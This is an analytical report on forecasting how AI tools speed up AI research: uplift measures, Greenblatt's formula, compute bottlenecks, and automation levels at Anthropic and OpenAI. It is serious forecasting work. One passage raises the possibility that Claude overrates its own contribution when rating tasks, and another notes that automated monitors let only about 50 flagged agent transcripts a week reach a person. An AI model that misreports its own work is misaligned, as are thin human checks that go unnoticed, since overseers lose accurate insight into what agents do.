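Their data still show a risk in Kwa's method. A 17.3-fold rise in lines would give an uplift of 4.2x under his half-share formula, yet releases rose only 1.3-fold. Releases are an imperfect measure of value, since each could contain more improvements than before, and a research script can be useful even if nobody releases it. But the comparison shows that someone who relies on lines of code, with no record of what the code achieved, could badly misjudge the uplift.

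More releases may not mean more benefit to users either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or users had not yet found them.

### Better models or more practice

The forecast also depends on why coding gains grow. If they grow because models improve, they can be used to measure that progress. If they grow mostly because developers are learning to use the tools, they could keep rising without better models, then level off even as models improve.

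He and colleagues found that developers' output rose with their accumulated use of AI. They tried to separate this from the effect of new models, but a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They concluded that their data could not distinguish the effect of accumulated use from that of new models.

Demirer and colleagues favor better models as the explanation for the growing gain. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain stayed fairly steady for months, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete showed no such rise while its underlying model stayed the same. This evidence is suggestive, but developers who start together also gain experience together, so a delayed benefit from practice could look much the same.

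### The review bottleneck

At many companies, another person must read a proposed code change before it becomes part of the product. AI can produce changes faster than people can read them, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck there. The company now has Claude check every proposed change for defects. A test on past code found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

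He and colleagues documented the same problem in more detail. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

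The decline in human review did not produce an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these checks cover short periods and would miss code that becomes hard to maintain later.

AI developers show some signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations with AI projects and found that people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traceable AI use than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. They also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds of pull request. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the growing number of pull requests may be leading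 developers to adopt AI reviewers.

Some bottlenecks may be easy to remove. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* quotes Demirer as saying that AI can help with steps that do not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Choosing what to build is harder to hand over to AI, and Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

Reducing human review can also make AI look more capable than it is. Suppose a change at the imaginary company used to take two hours to write and one hour to review. AI cuts the writing to 15 minutes, so the total falls from 180 minutes to 75, an uplift of 2.4x. The company then stops human review of a third of its changes. The average time per change falls to 55 minutes and the uplift rises to 3.3x, although the AI has not improved. A forecaster who saw only the number of merged changes would wrongly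 treat the increase as progress toward automated research.

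## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Even if the imaginary company knew for certain that its serial labor acceleration was 2x, its models would not improve twice as fast. Suppose a researcher takes one day to write the code for an experiment, which then runs for two days. If AI halves the writing time, the cycle falls from 3 days to 2.5, a speed-up of 1.2x. The researcher could write the next experiment while the last one runs, but if the company's chips are already in constant use, extra experiments would have to wait.

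Some AI progress also has little to do with how fast researchers work. Models improve partly because of better algorithms and partly because of larger training runs, and the size of a training run depends on how many chips the company can buy. Any estimate of progress based on uplift has to account for both limits.

### Greenblatt's conversion

In an appendix to the Redwood Research post on the 4x figure, Greenblatt makes the conversion in two steps:

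$$R = S^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}, \qquad P = \tfrac{2}{3}R + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

S is the serial labor acceleration, C is the growth in computing power for experiments, R is the research speed-up, and P is the overall progress speed-up. The exponents add up to 1, so if staff worked three times as fast and had three times the computing power, research would go three times as fast. To find the effect of AI tools alone, Greenblatt leaves computing power unchanged (C = 1).

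A serial labor acceleration of 4x, the figure from Anthropic's poll, then gives a research speed-up of 4^0.55, or about 2.15x. Greenblatt thinks about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms, and only that part speeds up. The other third comes from larger training runs, so overall progress is about 1.75x as fast.

To double overall progress, research has to more than double in speed, because the other third of progress does not speed up. Solving ⅔R + ⅓ = 2 gives a research speed-up of 2.5x, which requires a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3x.

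The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, and he finds labor exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible too. The table shows what each would imply.

| Labor exponent | Research speed-up from 4x labor | Overall speed-up from 4x labor | Labor acceleration that doubles research | Labor acceleration that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 2.7x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
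| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 10x | 21x |

A company with a true 4x gain would already have doubled its overall progress if the exponent were 0.7, but would be about a third of the way to doubling it if the exponent were 0.3. The choice of exponent matters less for small gains. Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55x for Anthropic gives an overall speed-up of between 1.09x and 1.24x across the same range.

Company spending offers a rough check on the exponent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the standard economic result that if a company divides its budget in the best way, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one-third, doubling overall progress would require a labor acceleration of almost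 16x.

However, Greenblatt's exponent applies to how fast people work, while a company's salary budget determines how many people it can hire. In the earlier example, doubling the workforce had the same effect as making everyone 1.5 times faster. If that were true of AI research, an exponent of one-third on headcount would correspond to 0.57 on speed, very close to Greenblatt's figure. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the 1.5 was only an illustration and the salary share predates the latest growth in computing power.

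The two-thirds share for algorithms is also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies on an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest. Using 46% instead of two-thirds in Greenblatt's formula raises the acceleration needed to double overall progress from 5.3x to 8.2x.

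Adding the two parts together may even be a mistake. Some algorithms are only worth using in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains when training uses a lot of computing power than when it uses little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, beyond some point, better algorithms don't help at all without more computing power for training. If AI research is at all like this, faster researchers could produce algorithms that the company can't use until it gets more chips, and Greenblatt's formula would overstate the speed-up.

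### Rival estimates of the uplift needed

Published figures for the uplift needed to double the pace of AI progress differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they refer to different kinds of progress.

| Estimate | What doubles | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Research only | About 3.5x |
| Greenblatt | Overall progress | About 5.3x |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands its model | Overall progress | About 8x |
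| Anthropic | Overall progress | Roughly ten times what it observes |

Kwa gets 3.5x from the first step of Greenblatt's formula, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2, and leaves out the second. His figure is therefore the point at which algorithmic research doubles in pace, when overall progress would be only 1.67x as fast. Kwa compares it with Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration, but that threshold is a doubling of the overall pace of Anthropic's AI progress, which would require 5.3x on Greenblatt's numbers. By the same formula, Kwa's 2.83x estimate from code output converts to an algorithmic research speed-up of 1.77x and an overall speed-up of about 1.5x.

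Greenblatt's estimate is close to the AI Futures Project's, given how uncertain the inputs are. He describes his formula as a simplified version of their model with somewhat different constants. Lowering his labor exponent from 0.55 to 0.44 would be enough to move his answer to 8x. Replacing his Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function with the AI Futures Model's central ρ of −0.15 would move it only to 5.9x.

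Anthropic's figure is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's formula. If the uplift Anthropic observes is the 4x from its poll, ten times that is 40x. The formula would turn 40x into an overall speed-up of more than 5x, although Greenblatt trusts it only for increases below about 30x. A 40x uplift would exactly double the overall speed only if the labor exponent were about 0.25, just outside the range he considers plausible.

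Anthropic may instead have meant ten times a smaller figure. If the company privately estimated its uplift at about 1.55x, progress would double at an uplift of about 16x, which fits a labor exponent of one-third. Greenblatt suggests another reading, in which the poll mostly records a general impression and Anthropic expects progress to double when the same poll gives 40x. He asked Anthropic to publish its model or have outsiders review it, but in July 2026 Kwa noted that the company's method was still not public. Until the method is public, a forecaster cannot tell whether Anthropic disagrees with Greenblatt about how research works or only about what the poll measured.

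### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Greenblatt's figures all rest on a Cobb-Douglas function, which puts no ceiling on the gain from extra labor. Under a CES function with an elasticity of 0.5, equal weights and fixed computing power, the research speed-up is

$$R = \frac{2S}{S+1}$$

Doubling labor makes research 1.33 times as fast, quadrupling it makes research 1.6 times as fast, and no amount of labor can make research more than twice as fast. Under Greenblatt's two-thirds split, overall progress could never be more than 1.67 times as fast.

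Tadepalli reports that economic models of AI-driven growth put the elasticity between different tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, so an elasticity of 0.5 is not extreme. But those values are based on how machines replace workers across the whole economy, which may have little to do with experiments on language models.

The history of the field gives one reason to doubt this pessimism. The computing power used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, far faster than the number of researchers. If the formula above holds today, it should also hold for the past. If each researcher had a thousandth of today's computing power, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up research by 0.05%. Hardly anyone believes that researchers mattered so little in 2012, so either the elasticity is higher or the present balance between labor and computing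 power is special for some reason.

The history is less decisive than it looks, because researchers had more than a decade to adapt their methods to cheaper computing power. A company whose labor force suddenly became ten times as productive would have to use methods designed for the old balance of labor and computing power. Substitution between the two could therefore be hard within a year even if it is easy over a decade.

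In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how much computing power and labor AI companies bought. They had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. The more companies respond to such a change by buying computing power instead of hiring, the easier it must be to substitute one for the other.

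Their main model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing power is not a bottleneck in the long run. However, experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If a company has ten times the computing power for research but its largest training run is also ten times bigger, it can run no more near-full-scale experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a second model in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

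The second model also weakens the argument from history, because the number of full-scale experiments a company can run may have changed very little even if total computing power has grown ten-million-fold.

The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was one-third of the computing power used for training, at every company and in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs in their second model. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing power going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

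In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies expected bottlenecks to limit the gains from extra research labor but not eliminate them. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each of their colleagues, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers estimated that this 900-fold increase in labor would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint.

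Their range is compatible with Greenblatt's formula, which gives an overall speed-up of 4.7x for staff who work 30 times as fast, before counting the extra copies. The whole range is above the 1.67x ceiling from the CES example. But the five came from the interviewers' professional networks and stressed how unsure they were, and the interviews took place in March 2024.

The interviews are more useful for their account of how labor could replace computing power. Small experiments usually take more coding time than computing time, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Researchers with more time could also catch subtle mistakes before wasting a run, stop unpromising runs early and choose each experiment more carefully. Some work, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular use, needs little computing power.

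The researchers agreed less about how much these methods would save. One said that many people already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another pointed out that some techniques work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for instance, might not have improved GPT-2 even though it worked for GPT-3, so a company that relied on small experiments could have discarded it.

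*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also calls the evidence on computing power mixed. It adds that some steps take time however fast researchers think. For example, a large training run can last three months or more, and researchers have to wait for it to finish unless they can improve an existing model instead of training a new one.

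### Diminishing returns to research effort

Greenblatt's speed-ups describe the pace at the moment the uplift arrives. He deliberately leaves out the tendency of discoveries to become harder as the easy ones run out. Researchers have already used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's two examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

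Economists usually represent this with the equation

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\, E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

A is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. E is research effort, which combines labor and computing power, and δ is a constant. A λ below 1 means that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that the better the algorithms are, the more effort it takes to improve them by another 1%.

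Because of β, a one-time uplift changes the pace only temporarily. Suppose that the imaginary company's research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, and that λ and β are both 1. AI then multiplies research effort by 2.15, Greenblatt's figure for a 4x labor acceleration, and the uplift stays at that level.

| Time since the uplift arrived | Pace of algorithmic progress compared with no AI |
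|---|---|
| At once | 2.15x |
| One year | 1.22x |
| Two years | 1.06x |

The company keeps its lead, but the lead never exceeds about eight months of progress, the time its research effort would have taken to grow 2.15-fold anyway. To hold the pace at 2.15x, AI would have to multiply research effort by another factor of 3.5 every year. With Greenblatt's exponent, that means the serial labor acceleration would have to rise about tenfold each year.

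The same problem affects one of Kwa's warnings. He notes that AI companies' computing power is tripling every year, which alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5x, research effort would be 5.1 times as high, and Kwa concludes that research would go 5.1 times as fast. But companies have needed rapid growth in computing power and staff just to keep up the recent pace, so much of the fivefold increase would go into finding ideas that are harder to find.

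How quickly returns diminish is therefore as important as the uplift itself. Researchers summarize it with the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The ratio matters most if AI does all the research, because better algorithms then provide more AI labor. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort improves algorithms by more than enough to double the effort again, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though humans no longer limit it.

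| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Tadepalli collects these estimates from earlier studies. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed near the values for AI research and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They also give reasons to think the true value of r is lower. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some gains attributed to algorithms may have depended on larger training runs. Researchers also had to measure effort by proxies such as the number of people publishing papers, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them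 too low.

### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up its own development without fully automating research. A better model raises uplift, which leads to better algorithms and then to a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is already strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stopped growing.

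They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three parts:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1. One doubling of effort gives one doubling of efficiency.
2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make research effort double again. This works out at about 15% more research effort for each point.

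To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no uplift at the time of the first model and a 4x uplift, the figure from Anthropic's poll, by the time of the second. The gain is then about 9% per point, well short of 15%, even though they think 4x is very likely an overestimate.

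The shortfall is probably larger, because the 4x gain is in labor, while the threshold is for all research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent, a 4x gain in labor becomes a 2.15x gain in research effort, or about 5% per point. His own estimate of 1.55x would give 1.5%. The comparison also mixes models, since the employees in Anthropic's poll used Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The table shows the threshold for several rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with their other values unchanged.

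| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest rate, the 9% estimate would exceed the threshold, but the 5% estimate would not. The threshold would be higher if research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving any faster, because r would then be lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume. Research effort may be growing that fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

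An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, labor would have risen by 17% per point over that stretch, and research effort by almost 10%. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point has been rising, so a loop that has been too weak on average since early 2025 may not stay too weak. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists behind the paper call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop, and uplift studies are supposed to measure that link.

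The gain per point could also fall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. People who work with these agents often say that the agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. An agent that can find only the easy improvements uses them up quickly, and its contribution then drops until a better model can find harder ones. Uplift measured before the easy improvements run out would overstate what the same agent could do a year later.

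In Tadepalli's model, a sustained acceleration in AI progress requires AI to take over more research tasks and also do more work per unit of computing power, because a fixed stock of chips has to be divided among more tasks. He finds that the first condition is probably met and the second is close to the borderline. Both hold in 49% of his simulations, although he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. An uplift figure by itself could therefore mislead a forecaster, since it might rise as AI takes on more tasks even if AI still needed too much computing power per task to sustain an acceleration.

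Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. If the program already uses half of the chip's capacity, even a perfect AI engineer can only double its speed. A company would see a high uplift and progress quickly at first, then slow down once the remaining gains had to come from work AI did not help with, such as designing a new kind of model.

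## How assistance differs from automation

The third claim behind the forecast is that the size of a productivity gain shows how much work is left to people. METR's forecasting model relies on this claim when it treats a 2x uplift as meaning that half the work is automated. But two laboratories with the same uplift can differ greatly in how close they are to operating without their staff.

### Two laboratories with a 2x uplift

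Suppose two laboratories each have 100 tasks a week, and every task used to take a person an hour. At the assisted laboratory, AI halves the time every task takes, but each one still needs a person. At the half-automated laboratory, AI does 50 of the tasks alone, and the other 50 still take a person an hour each. Each laboratory now needs 50 hours of human work a week instead of 100.

| | Assisted laboratory | Half-automated laboratory |
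|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 2x | 2x |
| Share automated, by METR's formula | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks that need nobody | 0 | 50 |

If all the staff took a week off, the assisted laboratory would finish nothing. The half-automated laboratory would finish up to 50 tasks, as long as none of them depended on the other 50. If both laboratories bought more chips, the half-automated one could run its 50 automated tasks many more times without hiring anyone, while the assisted one would need half an hour of someone's time for every extra task.

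A larger uplift would not show which kind of laboratory a company is. If the assisted laboratory's tools improved until people worked 100 times as fast, someone would still spend 36 seconds on each task that used to take an hour. METR's formula would put the automated share at 99%, although the true share would be zero.

Real companies are probably a mixture. If a share f of the old work needs nobody and people do the rest s times faster, then

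$$U = \frac{s}{1-f}, \qquad f = 1 - \frac{s}{U}$$

where U is the uplift on old tasks. The table gives the share automated for two values of U.

| Speed-up on tasks that still need a person (s) | Share automated if U = 2 | Share automated if U = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 50% | 75% |
| 1.5x | 25% | 63% |
| 2x | 0% | 50% |
| 4x | not possible | 0% |

METR's formula corresponds to the first row, so it gives the largest share consistent with a given uplift, provided AI does not slow people down. A company would have to time the tasks its staff still work on, or count the tasks they did not work on at all, to estimate the share more precisely.

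The assisted laboratory could still develop AI much faster than before. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly because, in METR's view, its argument left out the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

### Why the warning comes late

Even if METR's formula is right, uplift gives little warning of full automation. Setting s = 1 gives U = 1/(1−f), the limiting case of Amdahl's law. If the automated share f grows by ten percentage points every year, uplift is only 2 five years before full automation.

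| Share automated (f) | Human hours left out of 100 | Uplift | Time until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2x | 5 years |
| 80% | 20 | 5x | 2 years |
| 90% | 10 | 10x | 1 year |
| 99% | 1 | 100x | 5 weeks |

The first five years of steady automation produce an uplift of only 2x. The next four raise it to 10x, and in the last year it grows without limit. Moving from 50% to 51% automated adds 0.04 to the uplift, while moving from 90% to 91% adds 1.1.

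Measurement error makes the early years even less informative. If a company measures an uplift of 2x and could be wrong by 20% either way, the automated share is between 38% and 58%, a range that covers about two years of progress in this example. At 10x, the same error covers only five months, but full automation is then a year away.

Part of the problem comes from expressing the gain as U. The human hours remaining from the original 100 fall in a straight line, so a forecaster who plotted 1/U instead would see steady progress from the start. But the assisted laboratory could produce the same line by cutting the time people spend on each task, so the forecaster could not tell from it whether people were about to become unnecessary.

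The warning could come even later if automating a task requires AI to handle every step. Suppose each task has ten steps of equal length, and the steps AI can't do are scattered at random. If AI can do half the steps, the uplift is 2x, but only about one task in 1,000 can be done without a person. At 80% of steps, the uplift is 5x and 11% of tasks need no person. At 99%, the uplift is 100x and 90% need no person. A laboratory that had automated almost no whole tasks could therefore automate most of them after a fairly small improvement in its AI. The assisted laboratory may be closer to full automation than the half-automated one if it lacks only an AI reliable enough to work unchecked.

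Companies that set an early-warning threshold face a similar difficulty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### If the remaining tasks are the hardest

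The steady ten points a year may be unrealistic, because companies will probably automate the easiest work first. Suppose instead that each year AI automates a third of the remaining work. The uplift then grows by half every year, from 1.5x to 2.25x to 3.4x, and reaches 10x after almost six years and 100x after about eleven. This case has no late surprise, but full automation never arrives because some work always remains.

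People will also spend more of their time on the work AI cannot do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. At the half-automated laboratory, staff who fill their week with the 50 remaining kinds of task would do twice as many of those tasks as before. If someone asked how much AI helped with the work they did themselves that week, they could truthfully answer "not at all".

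How automation proceeds also depends on why the remaining tasks are hard. AI may take them over one at a time if each needs a different ability, but one advance could automate them together if they all need the same ability, such as judging which research ideas are promising. A 5x uplift is possible in either case, because uplift depends only on how long the remaining work takes.

### Epoch AI's automation levels

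These problems are a reason to ask about automation directly. The tasks in O\*NET, the catalog of occupations that Tamkin and McCrory used, are too broad for AI research. One task for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". In June 2026 Epoch AI published a more detailed list, described in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Epoch's researchers split tasks whose parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

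They then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic later labeled these levels AL0 to AL5. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What AI does | Example: a training run keeps crashing |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer finds and fixes the fault by hand |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
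| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task | AI suggests causes, and the engineer tests them |
| AL3 | Does large parts under close direction | The engineer decides what to change, and AI writes the fix |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a general request | The engineer asks for a working run, then approves the fix |
| AL5 | Does the whole task alone | AI notices the crash, fixes it and restarts the run |

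Every task at the assisted laboratory would be in the range AL2 to AL4. The half-automated laboratory would have half its tasks at AL5 and the rest at AL0. The levels therefore distinguish the two laboratories, even though their uplift is the same.

These scales are less precise about how much human work is left. A task at AL4 might need an hour of supervision or ten seconds of approval. The top level is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's level 5 allows "little or no human involvement", while Anthropic's version requires that no human be in the loop. A task that needs a person for one minute a month could count as fully automated under Epoch AI's definition but not Anthropic's.

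Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. It also points out that forecasters would need to know which tasks have to be automated before AI progress speeds up dramatically. For example, AI systems may never need to write a memo summarizing their results if they exchange information in other ways. They might even make progress by methods unlike today's research, which a list of human tasks would not include.

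### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic used this scale to rate its own work. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company built the R&D Automation Index in three stages:

1. It collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
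3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned an automation level.

In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, meaning that Claude "led" it, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5 an AI system would identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

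The index indicates that people were still involved in every kind of work Anthropic measured, which uplift cannot show. Anthropic therefore looks much more like the assisted laboratory than the half-automated one. A simple calculation shows how misleading METR's formula would be here. Suppose the index's shares were shares of old working time, with 26% at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% below AL3. The uplift would then depend on how much human time each level still takes.

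| Human time at AL4 | Human time at AL3 | Uplift | Share automated, by METR's formula | Share at AL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the original | Four-fifths of the original | 1.5x | 32% | 0% |
| A tenth of the original | Half of the original | 2.2x | 55% | 0% |

Both uplifts are in the range that other evidence suggests for Anthropic, though the time needed at each level is a guess.

A modest improvement in AI could produce the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Suppose a task counts as AL4 once AI does 70% of it, and that in February AI's contribution to different tasks was spread evenly between 40% and 70%. If its contribution to every task then grew by eight percentage points, about 27% of the tasks would reach AL4. A large change in the share at AL4 is therefore weaker evidence of a large change in capability than it seems. Likewise, many tasks could be close to needing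 nobody even if the share at AL5 is zero.

Another problem is that Anthropic took the tasks from July 2026, when its staff already had powerful agents, so they probably include Cadillac tasks. Suppose a team that used to do 100 hours of work has since added dashboards that would take 35 hours by hand. If AI leads only the dashboard work, it leads 26% of the total, even though it has taken over none of the work the team did before.

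Anthropic's ratings are also hard for anyone else to check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Claude could overrate its own contribution. It could also miss discussions that nobody wrote down, which would understate people's contribution if they settle the hardest questions in conversation. Anthropic could test the ratings by having its researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

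People can also end up supervising very little of the work without any change in the automation level. Raj reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. An employee who approves an agent's final result may therefore have seen very little of the work that produced it.

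### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, it is close to AL4, and a company could meet it even if every task still needed a person. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, also working under human supervision, by March 2028.

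OpenAI also published figures on how often its agents need help. It used an AI classifier to examine tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, and included only those whose outcome the classifier could determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

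This measure is more useful for the third claim than an uplift figure because it indicates how often an agent could finish a task without human help. The true share is lower than it appears, since the measure leaves out failed tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 70 out of 100 such tasks, and people step in during 40 of the 70. Agents then complete only 30 of the 100 tasks without help along the way, and someone still has to choose each task and judge the result. But an intervention could be a one-line clarification that the agent might have managed without.

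Researchers also decide which tasks to hand over. If they respond to better agents by giving them harder work, the intervention rate could stay the same while the agents improve. OpenAI partly allows for this by grouping tasks by length, but two six-hour tasks can differ greatly in how clearly they are specified.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor, so agents accounted for about 76% of all hours worked. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all night on a failed approach adds far more to the total than one that finishes a day's work in ten minutes.

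The difference between assistance and automation also depends on the kind of work AI does. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories and found that every category had grown since January, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Counting output can understate planning, since a decision takes few words, but OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

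AI may have replaced people in at least one area. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. That part of those teams' work has largely disappeared, though the researchers who used to attend still have to describe their problems to an agent.

### Choosing the next step

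If people mainly contribute judgment, a forecaster needs to know how quickly AI is acquiring it. Anthropic tested this by comparing Claude's choice of the next step in a research task with a person's. Anthropic selected 129 cases because the person had made a mistake, and Claude's choice was better in 64% of them. In 127 cases where the person had chosen well, Claude's choice was better only about 20% of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a result of 51% for the first group in November 2025, so Claude improved by 13 percentage points in about five months.

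The 64% figure could easily give the wrong impression on its own. Even a mediocre adviser will often beat a choice already known to be bad. How Claude compares with people overall depends on how often people make mistakes. If a share e of their choices are mistakes, Claude's choice is better in a share

$$0.64e + 0.20(1-e)$$

of all cases. If people choose badly a fifth of the time, Claude does better in 29% of cases. For Claude to do better in half of them, people would have to choose badly 68% of the time. The calculation assumes that the selected cases are typical of good and bad decisions, which may not be true.

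The same results look more favorable if Claude advises people instead of replacing them. A researcher who could always recognize the better of two choices would gain from Claude's suggestion in 29% of cases and lose only the time spent reading it in the rest. Without the researcher, the company would also have to accept Claude's choice in the other 71%, where it was no better and often worse. An AI with imperfect judgment can thus raise the uplift without reducing the need for a person.

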